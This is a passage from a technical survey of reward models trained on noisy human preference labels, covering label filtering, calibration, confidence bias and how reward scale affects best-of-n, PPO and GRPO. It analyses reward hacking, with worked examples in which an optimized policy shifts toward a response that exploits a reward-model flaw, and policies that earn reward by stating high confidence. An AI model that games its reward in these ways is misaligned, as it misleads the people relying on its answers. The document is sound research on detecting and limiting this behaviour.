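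Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two weakest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths fixed much of this. The next two tenths produced models that were right about half the time. The strongest tenth, which led to overfitting with hard labels but not with softened ones, did not produce the best model. The size of the margin also varied more across the ten models at both extremes than in the middle.

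A vote like this averages out random differences between training runs, but it can't correct an error that all ten models learned from their shared data. One way to address this is to use judges trained on other data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) included such judges in a comparison of 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained policies on the cleaned data with DPO and scored the responses with a separate reward model, so their results measure the quality of the data but don't directly measure the margins of a reward model trained on it.

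The best method on all four datasets dropped every pair whose label contradicted the majority of six public reward models. Reversing those labels instead gave worse results on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward was 8.48 after dropping, 6.32 with no cleaning and 3.18 after reversing. Across the five detection methods tested with both treatments, dropping beat reversing in 16 of 20 comparisons.

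The reason appears to be that many flagged pairs have problems other than a reversed label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the labels were correct, and reversing a correct label adds an error, while dropping it loses one comparison.

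Some of the differences may be due to chance. The researchers also tried dropping only the labels that all six models rejected, which are a subset of those the majority rejected. On PKU-SafeRLHF this gave an average reward of 3.27, about half the score with no cleaning, and it is hard to see why removing the most suspicious labels would lower the score so much.

### Small-loss selection and confirmation bias

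Small-loss selection needs only the model being trained. In each batch, it computes the loss of every pair, trains on the pairs with the lowest loss and skips the rest. Mislabeled pairs usually have a high loss early on because neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize individual labels. The symmetric losses greatly reduce the effect of a label that contradicts a confident score, while small-loss selection removes that effect entirely.

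The weakness of this method is confirmation bias. Suppose the model has mistakenly learned to score one kind of response a point too high. A correct label that contradicts the mistake has a loss of 1.31, and a flipped label that agrees with it has a loss of 0.31, so the algorithm skips the correct label and trains on the flipped one. This makes the mistake larger, which raises the correct label's loss further.

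CRM, the method of Zhang, Jing and colleagues, uses two reward models to reduce this bias. At the start of each epoch, it sorts the training pairs by margin, from widest to narrowest, so that the models train on easy pairs first. In each batch, each model trains on the pairs with the lowest loss under the other model. The researchers set the share of pairs dropped to 20% for the original data and for data with 20% of labels flipped, and to 30% for data with 40% flipped. After training, they kept whichever model did better on held-out data.

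The exchange helps because the two models make partly different mistakes. If one model wrongly rejects a pair, it can still receive that pair from the other model, if the other accepts it. The easy-first order keeps the two models at a similar level, so neither passes on many errors before the harder pairs arrive.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning, for 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF. ROPO is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses.

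| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic loss | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 69.76 | 69.25 | 57.19 |
| Flip correction (rDPO) | 73.98 | 69.18 | 62.81 |
| ROPO | 72.49 | 72.89 | 51.27 |
| One model selecting its own data | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model, easy-first order, nothing dropped | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
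| Exchange without the easy-first order | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

With 40% of labels flipped, CRM scores nearly 10 points above plain training, while all three robust losses score below plain training. Self-selection gains only 3 points, fewer than the 7 gained by a single model that trained on easy examples first and dropped none, which fits the account of confirmation bias. Since that single model gets most of CRM's gain, much of the improvement on noisy data doesn't require filtering.

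CRM's gain comes from more than having two models. Without added flips, two independently trained reward models scored 68.79 when combined, while CRM's two models scored 76.42 and 77.63 separately. Training with CRM takes 2.6 times as much computation as training one model of the same size. CRM's advantage was much smaller on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, where accuracy at 40% flips was 61.1% for CRM and 60.0% for plain training.

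Zhang, Jing and colleagues also checked how well the loss picks out flipped labels. They flipped 40% of the labels and looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of those pairs, 83% had flipped labels when the model was trained with CRM, compared with 78% under plain training. Dropping the pairs chosen by CRM's losses would leave about 11% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with 15% for the plain model's. Reversing the labels of the pairs chosen by CRM's losses would leave about 14% wrong but keep all the data. Relabeling does nearly as well as dropping when random flips are the only problem, which may be why it looks better in simulations than on the real data that Yeh and Li cleaned.

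More filtering can reduce accuracy. On data with 40% of labels flipped, CRM's accuracy rose from 69.76 to 74.36 as the share of data it discarded increased from 10% to 30%, then fell to 69.79 when it discarded 40%, the true flip rate. At that setting, the filter discards many correct labels unless it is nearly perfect.

### Partial optimal transport

SelectiveRM, the filter that Pan and colleagues developed, checks each label against the model's scores for similar responses. It uses ratings of single responses, which the researchers reduce to two classes, so its training involves no comparisons and no margins. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector z. Matching the label r_i of one response to the predicted score r̂_j of another then has the cost

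C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

Optimal transport matches all the labels to all the predictions with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is small if the two responses are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. Partial optimal transport matches only a fraction κ of the total and leaves out whatever would add the most mismatch. The model trains on the matched labels, and the matching is then repeated with the new predictions.

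Suppose nine of ten similar answers have good ratings and one has a bad rating. The model predicts good ratings for all ten, so matching the bad label to any of them carries a high penalty, as does matching it to a distant response. The bad label is therefore among the first to be removed, even if it reflects the real opinion of one careful rater in ten.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured the squared error of the predicted ratings on clean test data. On HelpSteer, the error was 0.083 with plain training, 0.080 with Co-teaching (an older method in which two networks exchange small-loss examples) and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089, 0.082 and 0.057. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out, since removing the distance term from the cost raised SelectiveRM's HelpSteer error only to 0.065. The best κ was close to one minus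 the flip rate, so the method works best with a good estimate of how many labels are wrong.

The main comparison used a small network on features from an existing reward model. Those features probably already distinguish good responses from bad ones, which would make mislabeled responses easier to find than when training a reward model from a general language model.

The theory behind the method assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores, which is false when a small difference matters. In an example from *CleanRM*, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one response changes the time to 2 PM. That wrong response could have a vector very similar to a correct one's.

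### Filtering out real disagreement

Many datasets are filtered before anyone trains on them. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and developers often replace several people's labels with the majority choice, which drops every minority label.

In a study of why labelers disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs where no labeler opposed the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave the response it preferred an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. These averages correspond to reward margins of about 1.3 and 0.7. Where most labelers had called the pair a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 66.3% for majority labels and 64.8% for all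 labels. On HelpSteer2 the effect on confidence was smaller, with averages of 75% and 72% on pairs where labelers agreed.

Majority labels widened the margins considerably in MultiPref but improved the ranking only slightly. Whether the wider margins are right depends on why the minority disagreed. If the minority's labels were mistakes, the majority labels partly undo the margin shrinkage that random flips cause. If they were real preferences, the reward model now overestimates how many people agree with the majority.

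Small margins don't reveal which pairs people disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to use them to identify pairs on which labelers strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A reward model that predicts both a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref, so it could help a developer treat disputed pairs separately, though not reliably.

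For some of the pairs that CRM's developers class as unreliable, it is hard to tell whether the label is wrong. In one, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the recorded winner gives advice while the loser refuses. The label may be a mistake, or the labeler may have been judging helpfulness, since HH-RLHF contains both helpfulness and harmlessness data. A filter resolves such cases in favor of whichever pattern is more common in the data.

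Weak preferences can also be useful if the model learns that they are weak. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates preference strength from signals such as response time, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The method ranks each labeler's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones wider margins. It compares times only within one labeler's work so that slow reading isn't mistaken for weak preference. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. Filtering would discard the slow comparisons and so remove the evidence that their margins should be narrow.

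### Hard pairs and narrower coverage

A correctly labeled pair can have a high loss because it is difficult or unusual. If a filter removes many such pairs, the reward model scores similar responses based on what it learned from easier pairs.

CRM's results on RewardBench suggest that this happens. The benchmark's Chat Hard category contains pairs in which the worse response looks good at first sight. With 40% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, CRM got 34.9% of these pairs right, compared with 44.1% for plain training. Guessing would get 50%, so both reward models usually scored the worse response higher, and CRM's did so more often. CRM did better in the reasoning category, scoring 86.2% compared with 72.5% for plain training.

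The same pattern appears with other training data. CRM did worse than plain training on Chat Hard in four of the five tests with flipped labels, by 1.5 to 9.2 points. This count excludes one test whose baseline scores duplicate those of another. Without added flips, CRM did about as well as plain training or better. We would expect this difference if noise makes it harder to tell difficult pairs from mislabeled ones, though the tests don't show which pairs CRM dropped.

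This loss doesn't show in the overall scores, which are also inconsistent with the category scores. At 40% flips, no single weighting of the four categories gives both 74.36 for CRM and 64.42 for plain training. If every category counts equally, CRM's lead is 5.0 points with no added flips, 3.9 with 20% and 1.5 with 40%, compared with 9.9 in the overall scores at 40%.

The majority vote that Yeh and Li tested narrows the data in another way. The pairs it kept in HelpSteer2 tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question, while many of those it removed had vague prompts. People send vague prompts, and a reward model trained on few of them may score the answers inaccurately. When Yeh and Li instead dropped the pairs with the lowest preference strength from UltraFeedback, the average reward fell steadily, from 4.11 with no cleaning to 3.99 with 10% of the pairs removed and 3.73 with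 40% removed. Because they used the cleaned data for supervised fine-tuning too, having fewer examples of good answers may also have contributed to the drop.

SelectiveRM's theoretical guarantee has a similar gap. It bounds the error only on the responses that the filter keeps.

Coverage matters more once a policy starts to change. Wang and colleagues found that reward models distinguish less clearly between a policy's responses as reinforcement learning moves them away from the training data. None of these studies compared filtered and unfiltered reward models on responses from an optimized policy, so they don't show whether filtering makes this worse. All three filters led to better policies in the reported tests, so any loss of coverage didn't outweigh the benefit there.

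### Keeping the data and adding trusted labels

*CleanRM* uses a small set of trusted labels, which supply information the noisy labels lack, to estimate a separate flip rate for each response. It picks rates that make the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones on similar responses, then puts these rates into the flip-corrected loss. It keeps all the data, so it doesn't narrow coverage. But it shares a problem with the flip-corrected loss, which is that nothing stops the margin from growing on memorized labels.

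Developers can also weight each comparison instead of deciding whether to drop it. In the example, counting each label for B as 0.32 of a label gives the correct margin of 2.20, even though nobody knows which of those labels are flips. The correct weight differs from pair to pair, so developers need a way to learn it.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses a trusted target set to learn a weight for each training comparison. The method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on the target set, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. With human labels from Chatbot Arena and a target set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578 on held-out target data. The best method that kept only a selected subset of the data reached 0.619. Weighting all comparisons equally gave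 about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 from a model that gives the two responses in every pair equal odds.

Much of this gain may come from finding comparisons relevant to science and coding, since the original data cover many other subjects. The choice of target still matters for the margins, because the logistic loss on trusted labels penalizes margins that are too wide or too narrow as well as wrong rankings. It can therefore correct the scale of the scores in a way that a filter based on the noisy labels can't.

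## Calibration: confidence about which label, on which responses

A reward model is calibrated if the preference probabilities it implies match how often those preferences hold. Among all pairs where σ(Δ) is 70%, people should prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time. The model is overconfident if they prefer it less often and underconfident if they prefer it more often.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the pairs into bins by implied probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs:

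ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average implied probability|

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 100 held-out pairs.

| Implied chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Pairs | Wins | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The model ranks 66 of the 100 pairs correctly, while its average confidence is 73%.

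For each pair, the table uses the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, instead counts every pair in both orders, so a 70% prediction for A over B also counts as a 30% prediction for B over A. Some such rule is necessary because if the recorded winner always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every bin, and almost any model would look underconfident.

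Calibration is separate from accuracy. If the model above implied 58%, 70% and 80% for its three groups, its ECE would be zero and it would still rank 66 pairs correctly. A model that gives every pair even odds is also perfectly calibrated but can't rank any of them.

Wide margins indicate miscalibration only if people agree less often than the margins imply. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) points out that widely spread scores push the implied probabilities toward 0 or 1. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the favorite has an implied probability above 95% in about 4% of random pairs. With a standard deviation of 3, the share rises to 49%.

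A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel within a bin. If people are unanimous on half of the pairs in the 80% bin and split 60 to 40 on the other half, the gap is zero even though the model's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on every pair. This matters for preference data because reward models often give disputed and undisputed pairs similar margins.

### Recorded labels, true preferences and shares of people

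Random label flips limit how confident a reward model calibrated to those labels can be. If careful judges prefer response A with probability p, and labels are flipped at rate ε, the share of labels favoring A is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which lies between ε and 1 − ε. A reward model calibrated to labels with a 20% flip rate therefore never predicts a preference above 80%. When careful judges would prefer A 99% of the time, it predicts only 79%, so it is underconfident about what people want. Held-out labels with the same flip rate can't reveal this, because the model's predictions match them.

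An ordinary reward model can still exceed the ceiling, because it isn't calibrated on every pair. In the earlier example with three responses, the two margins of 1.05 add up to 2.10, which implies an 89% probability that A is preferred to C. That is overconfident about the recorded labels, which favor A 79% of the time, and underconfident about the true preference, which is 99%.

The choice of standard changes which training method looks best. The table uses the earlier example, with a true preference of 90%, a flip rate of 20% and many labels per pair.

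| Training | Implied preference | Error against the true 90% | Error against the recorded 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic loss | 74% | −16 points | 0 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 69% | −21 | −5 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 (cDPO) | 64% | −26 | −10 |
| Flip correction, ε = 0.2 | 90% | 0 | +16 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 96% | +6 | +22 |
| Dropping every minority label | Near 100% | +10 | +26 |

A developer who measured calibration on noisy held-out labels would keep the plain loss and reject flip correction as overconfident, even though flip correction gives the right answer here. If flips are uniform and the developer knows ε, they can fix this by applying the same correction to the observed share before comparing it with the predicted probability.

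The last two rows show real overconfidence, which a careless test can miss. If the developer applies the same filter to the training and held-out sets, the minority labels disappear from both and an unbounded margin looks justified. Memorization is just as hard to detect on the training pairs, because the model gives each recorded winner nearly 100% and the ECE, measured against those same labels, is close to zero. The overconfidence appears only on new pairs with unfiltered labels.

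When people's preferences differ, developers may want the implied probability to match the share of people who prefer a response. Majority labels overstate support for the more popular response. If 90% of people prefer A, the majority of three random labelers prefers A 97% of the time.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions so that the fraction of them favoring a response matches the fraction of annotators who favor it. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of people with similar values, so the same difference in scores can mean a firm preference in one group and a weak one in another.

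The share of people who prefer a response doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, a calibrated model scores A higher. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that, when preferences depend on something the model can't observe and training pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley-Terry optimum ranks responses by their average chance of winning, not by their average value to people. In the paper's own experiments with candidates drawn mostly from the model's predictions, even the ranking by average chance of winning failed in 107 of 153 conditions.

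### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to fix miscalibration is to divide every score by a constant T, which the developer picks to minimize the logistic loss on held-out labels. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. Since T is positive, no margin changes sign and every ranking stays the same.

For the 100 held-out pairs above, the best T is about 1.9. The implied probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95% become 55%, 68% and 83%, and the ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.026. Accuracy is still 66%. The remaining error is there because one constant can only balance the groups against each other. The best T satisfies

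Σ Δ·(σ(Δ/T) − y) = 0

where y is 1 if the higher-scoring response won and 0 if it lost. Errors therefore cancel on average, with wide margins counting most. In the example, the scaled model is slightly underconfident in the first two groups and slightly overconfident in the third.

Like any method that relies on labels, temperature scaling is affected by flipped ones. If the held-out labels contain the same flips, the best T moves the model toward the recorded shares. With clean labels, a T of 0.48 would restore the 90% preference in the example, but it would raise a 99% preference from 79% to only 94%. Rescaling also can't correct the ranking when a model puts two responses in the wrong order. It only changes how strongly the model favors the wrong one, though that can matter to a policy trained with a fixed β.

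More flexible methods can change rankings. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) applied matrix scaling, which mixes the log-probabilities of all the answer options, to three versions of a language model answering multiple-choice questions. The scaling cut their ECE by 40 to 64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points.

### The highest-scoring of many responses

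Held-out pairs measure how a reward model does on typical responses, but best-of-n picks the response with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores highly. The model gives such a response a 99% chance of beating an ordinary one, but people prefer it only 10% of the time. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw adds less than 0.002 to the ECE. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one, which best-of-n then selects.

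Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration about first place, even without rare flaws. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that neither kind of calibration implies the other. The following case swaps the model and the population in one of their examples. A third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide equally among the other four orders. People split evenly on every pair, so a reward model that gives all three responses the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But those scores also imply that each response is the favorite of a third of people, when B is the favorite of a sixth and A and C are each the favorite of five twelfths.

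Thies and colleagues also used RewardBench 2 to measure how well calibrated public reward models are when picking the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that small errors in these tasks can ruin a response, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

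Four responses from a benchmark are still very different from the output of an optimized policy. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated and those trained on mixed data were slightly underconfident. According to the paper, these results could be trusted for reinforcement learning only while the policy's scores stayed within the tested range.

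In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study methods for removing one bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward model. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether the method worked, moved the problem to another feature or made the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true reward. Calibration error on held-out pairs is such a score. Testers can distinguish these outcomes by using responses from the optimized policy and tracking other features as well. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported the evidence needed to do so.

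### What researchers have measured

Papers on noise-robust reward models rarely report calibration at known flip rates. For instance, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* with 10 to 40% label noise. At 40%, it beat plain Bradley-Terry training in accuracy by up to 16.7%, but higher accuracy can come with better or worse calibration.

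*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences instead of just a winner and a loser. It finds that these models make far fewer errors with wide margins and are less confident on subtle pairs. The paper treats robustness to label noise as a separate question, so these results are evidence more about the effect of richer labels than about resistance to wrong ones.

Calibration measurements made without added noise vary widely. The models in *RewardUQ* had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback. Their error would probably have been higher if the researchers hadn't chosen training settings partly for low calibration error on validation data. The smaller models gave most pairs close to even odds and were slightly overconfident on the rest. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter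 baseline and 10.6% and 5.2% for its own two models. It measures whether responses fall into the right quality tier (bad, normal or good), so these errors aren't comparable with errors on pairs.

The errors in the table of training methods are therefore predictions from the formulas. Testing them would mean flipping a known share of training labels and measuring each model's calibration on clean labels.

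### Confidence stated in words

A language model can also state its confidence, for example by ending an answer with "Confidence: 9", and a reward model scores that statement along with the rest of the text. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench and made two versions of each, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and one with 0 to 3. Reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its RewardBench pair.

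The paper then measures how well policies' stated confidence matched their accuracy. It reports that ordinary PPO worsened this match, but its results for Llama3-8B are mixed, with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after PPO in 9 of 12 tests. When some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, ECE was higher than before PPO in 9 of 12 tests. This suggests that the bias does the most harm when the policy can earn reward by sounding sure.

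Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on the winning response and low stated confidence on the losing one. PPO-C removes the statement before scoring the answer, then adjusts the reward r to

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence then pays off on answers that score above average and costs reward on the others. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the ECE was 0.222 with the ordinary reward model, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Accuracy was about 77% in all three cases.

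A low ECE on ordinary comparisons doesn't rule this bias out, because the responses being compared seldom state a confidence level. Newer reward models still have it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and all preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

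Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers and removing it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for stated confidence levels needed tuning. At full strength it raised the correlation between the confidence a model favored and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

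Correcting another problem, such as response length, can also make a policy's language overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO, subtracting a length penalty from the reward. The responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

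## What best-of-n and PPO respond to: order, scale and spread

The case for worrying about overconfident reward models is an argument in three steps:

1. Noise-robust training widens the reward model's margins.
2. Wider margins increase the optimization pressure on the policy.
3. More pressure makes the policy exploit more of the reward model's errors.

Robust training doesn't always widen margins. Label smoothing narrows them, while flip correction and R3M with a small λ widen them. The effect of a wider margin also depends on the optimizer, so removing the effect of bad labels doesn't necessarily make the policy worse.

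### Best-of-n uses only the order

If a developer applies any increasing function to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, best-of-n still picks the same response. Doubling every margin, dividing by a temperature or squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 changes nothing. Overconfidence alone therefore can't harm best-of-n, and a robust loss affects the result only if it changes which response comes first. (Scale does matter if the system adds up scores from several reward models, because the one with the widest margins then counts most.)

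### A uniform rescaling is a change of β

PPO with a KL penalty does respond to scale. If every score is multiplied by c, the objective becomes

E[c·r] − β·KL = c·(E[r] − (β/c)·KL)

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c.

Suppose the reference policy gives one of three responses to a prompt. The hacked response exploits a flaw in the reward model.

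| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Hacked | 0.01 | −2 | 1.5 |

The next table shows how often each response appears after optimization, and the average true reward. The KL-penalized rows give the optimal policy at β = 1 when all scores are multiplied by the scale shown. The best-of-n results are the same at every scale.

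| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Hacked | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, scale 1 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| KL penalty, scale 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| KL penalty, scale 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty, scale 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| Best of 4 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Best of 16 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
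| Best of 64 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.42 |

With β fixed, widening the margins does eventually cause the damage the argument predicts. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as exponentially tilting the output distribution, which can amplify a misspecified reward. At scale 4, the tilt multiplies the odds of the hacked response over the ordinary one by e⁶, or about 400.

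But a developer who receives the scale-4 reward model and raises β to 4 gets the same policy as at scale 1. The best result the KL penalty can give in this example is 0.156, at a scale of about 1.7, and the right β gives that result whatever the reward model's original scale. Uniform overconfidence is therefore harmful only if the developer keeps a β that suited an earlier reward model, or can't measure true quality well enough to choose a new β.

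In practice, settings other than β also depend on the scale of the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that very large rewards make PPO's value function harder to train, which leads to unstable and overly aggressive updates. A developer may therefore have to adjust learning rates too.

More pressure doesn't always mean more exploitation, either. In the example, true reward rises before it falls. With β = 1, the rate at which the optimal policy's true reward changes as the scale c grows is

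d E[true reward] / dc = Cov(true reward, score)

where the covariance is over the responses that the policy at that scale produces. More pressure helps as long as responses with higher scores still tend to be better among those the policy now writes. At a scale of 1.7, the hacked response makes up about 8% of the output, and its bad result cancels out the benefit of the good one. The curves that researchers have measured for gold reward have the same rise and fall.

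### Uneven margins

Robust losses rarely rescale all margins by the same factor. For example, R3M with a small λ widens margins most for pairs whose labels are almost evenly split.

No choice of β corrects this. Suppose the hacked response scores 3 instead of 1.5 and the other two scores stay the same. The order hasn't changed, so best-of-n gives the same results. At β = 1, however, the KL-penalized policy's true reward falls from 0.13 to −0.12. Raising β helps, but a penalty strong enough to suppress the hacked response also suppresses the good one, so the highest true reward any β achieves is 0.072, barely above the reference policy's 0.070.

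Margins can also be uneven across prompts. Suppose one prompt has the original three responses and scores, and a second prompt has the same responses with every score four times as large. With the best single β, the policy changes too little on the first prompt and too much on the second, and the average true reward is 0.125. It would be 0.156 if each prompt had its own β.

### What normalization removes

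Many training setups rescale rewards before training the policy on them. Batch normalization subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over many prompts. This cancels any rescaling that applies equally to all prompts, but it leaves the second prompt's scores four times as far apart as the first's.

GRPO usually normalizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses, and the result is called the advantage. This also cancels differences in scale between prompts, so a reward model that is overconfident about every response to one prompt gives the same update as a well-calibrated one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains.

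In larger groups, the advantages keep the relative spacing of the scores. Suppose a group of eight responses from the example has six ordinary ones, one good one and one hacked one. With the original scores, the good response has an advantage of 1.24 and the hacked one 2.14. If the hacked response scores 6 instead, its advantage rises only to 2.61, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65. But that single overconfident score lowers the good response's advantage to 0.06, so the update hardly encourages it.

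Normalizing within each prompt also turns tiny differences into large ones. In a group of four where three responses score 0 and one scores 1, the advantages are −0.58 and 1.73. They are the same if the fourth response scores 0.01 instead of 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem by modeling each score as the true value plus noise. If the noise is large compared with the differences in true value, dividing by the standard deviation mostly amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a prompt's gradient estimate. For a given amount of reward noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

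Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

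This matters for robust training because a calibrated reward model gives nearly equal scores to responses that people like equally, and GRPO magnifies whatever small error separates them. Prompts on which the responses hardly differ count as much as prompts with a clear winner. Normalization therefore removes useful information about how strong preferences are, along with the overconfidence.

### If the ranking is right, confidence does no harm

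Nishimori and colleagues, whose symmetric losses recover the order of responses but not the size of their margins, prove that the order is enough for some improvement. Their theorem assumes that

- the set of possible responses is finite;
- the reference policy gives every response some probability;
- at least two responses differ in true reward.

If the reward model always scores the better of two responses higher, the optimal KL-penalized policy has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

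The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a weight proportional to exp(r/β). The change in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and this weight. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, the weight rises with the true reward, so the covariance is positive and average true reward increases.

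The formula for the effect of scale also implies that if the ranking is correct, true reward never falls as the scale grows, because the covariance between true reward and score can't be negative under any policy. Overconfidence in a reward model therefore causes overoptimization only when the model ranks some responses incorrectly, by strengthening the effect of those errors.

A perfect ranking is hard to reach. Nishimori and colleagues show that their losses produce one if the comparisons cover every pair of responses, careful judgments usually favor the better response, flips don't depend on the content of the responses, and the data are unlimited. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't fully extend to finite data and that people mislabel similar responses more often. Fu and colleagues' main reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. In the three-response example, one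 wrongly ranked response with a base probability of 1% was enough to make strong optimization harmful.

### Which ranking errors matter

The optimal policy describes where training would end, but developers usually stop long before that. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path that training takes. They use a simple policy with exact gradients and no KL penalty. If the responses share no features, the log-weight of each response changes at the rate

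π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

so a rare response gains slowly even if its score is high. At the start of the three-response example, the rate is 0.081 for the good response and 0.014 for the hacked one. The good response therefore pulls ahead at first, although the optimal KL-penalized policy favors the hacked one at every scale. Doubling all the scores doubles both rates, so the policy follows the same path twice as fast.

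Shang and colleagues prove that errors in the scores of sufficiently rare responses have little effect on training up to a given time. The larger the error, the rarer the response must be, and the highest probability it can have shrinks exponentially with training time. A flawed response must therefore be rarer for the result to apply if the reward model favors it by a wide margin.

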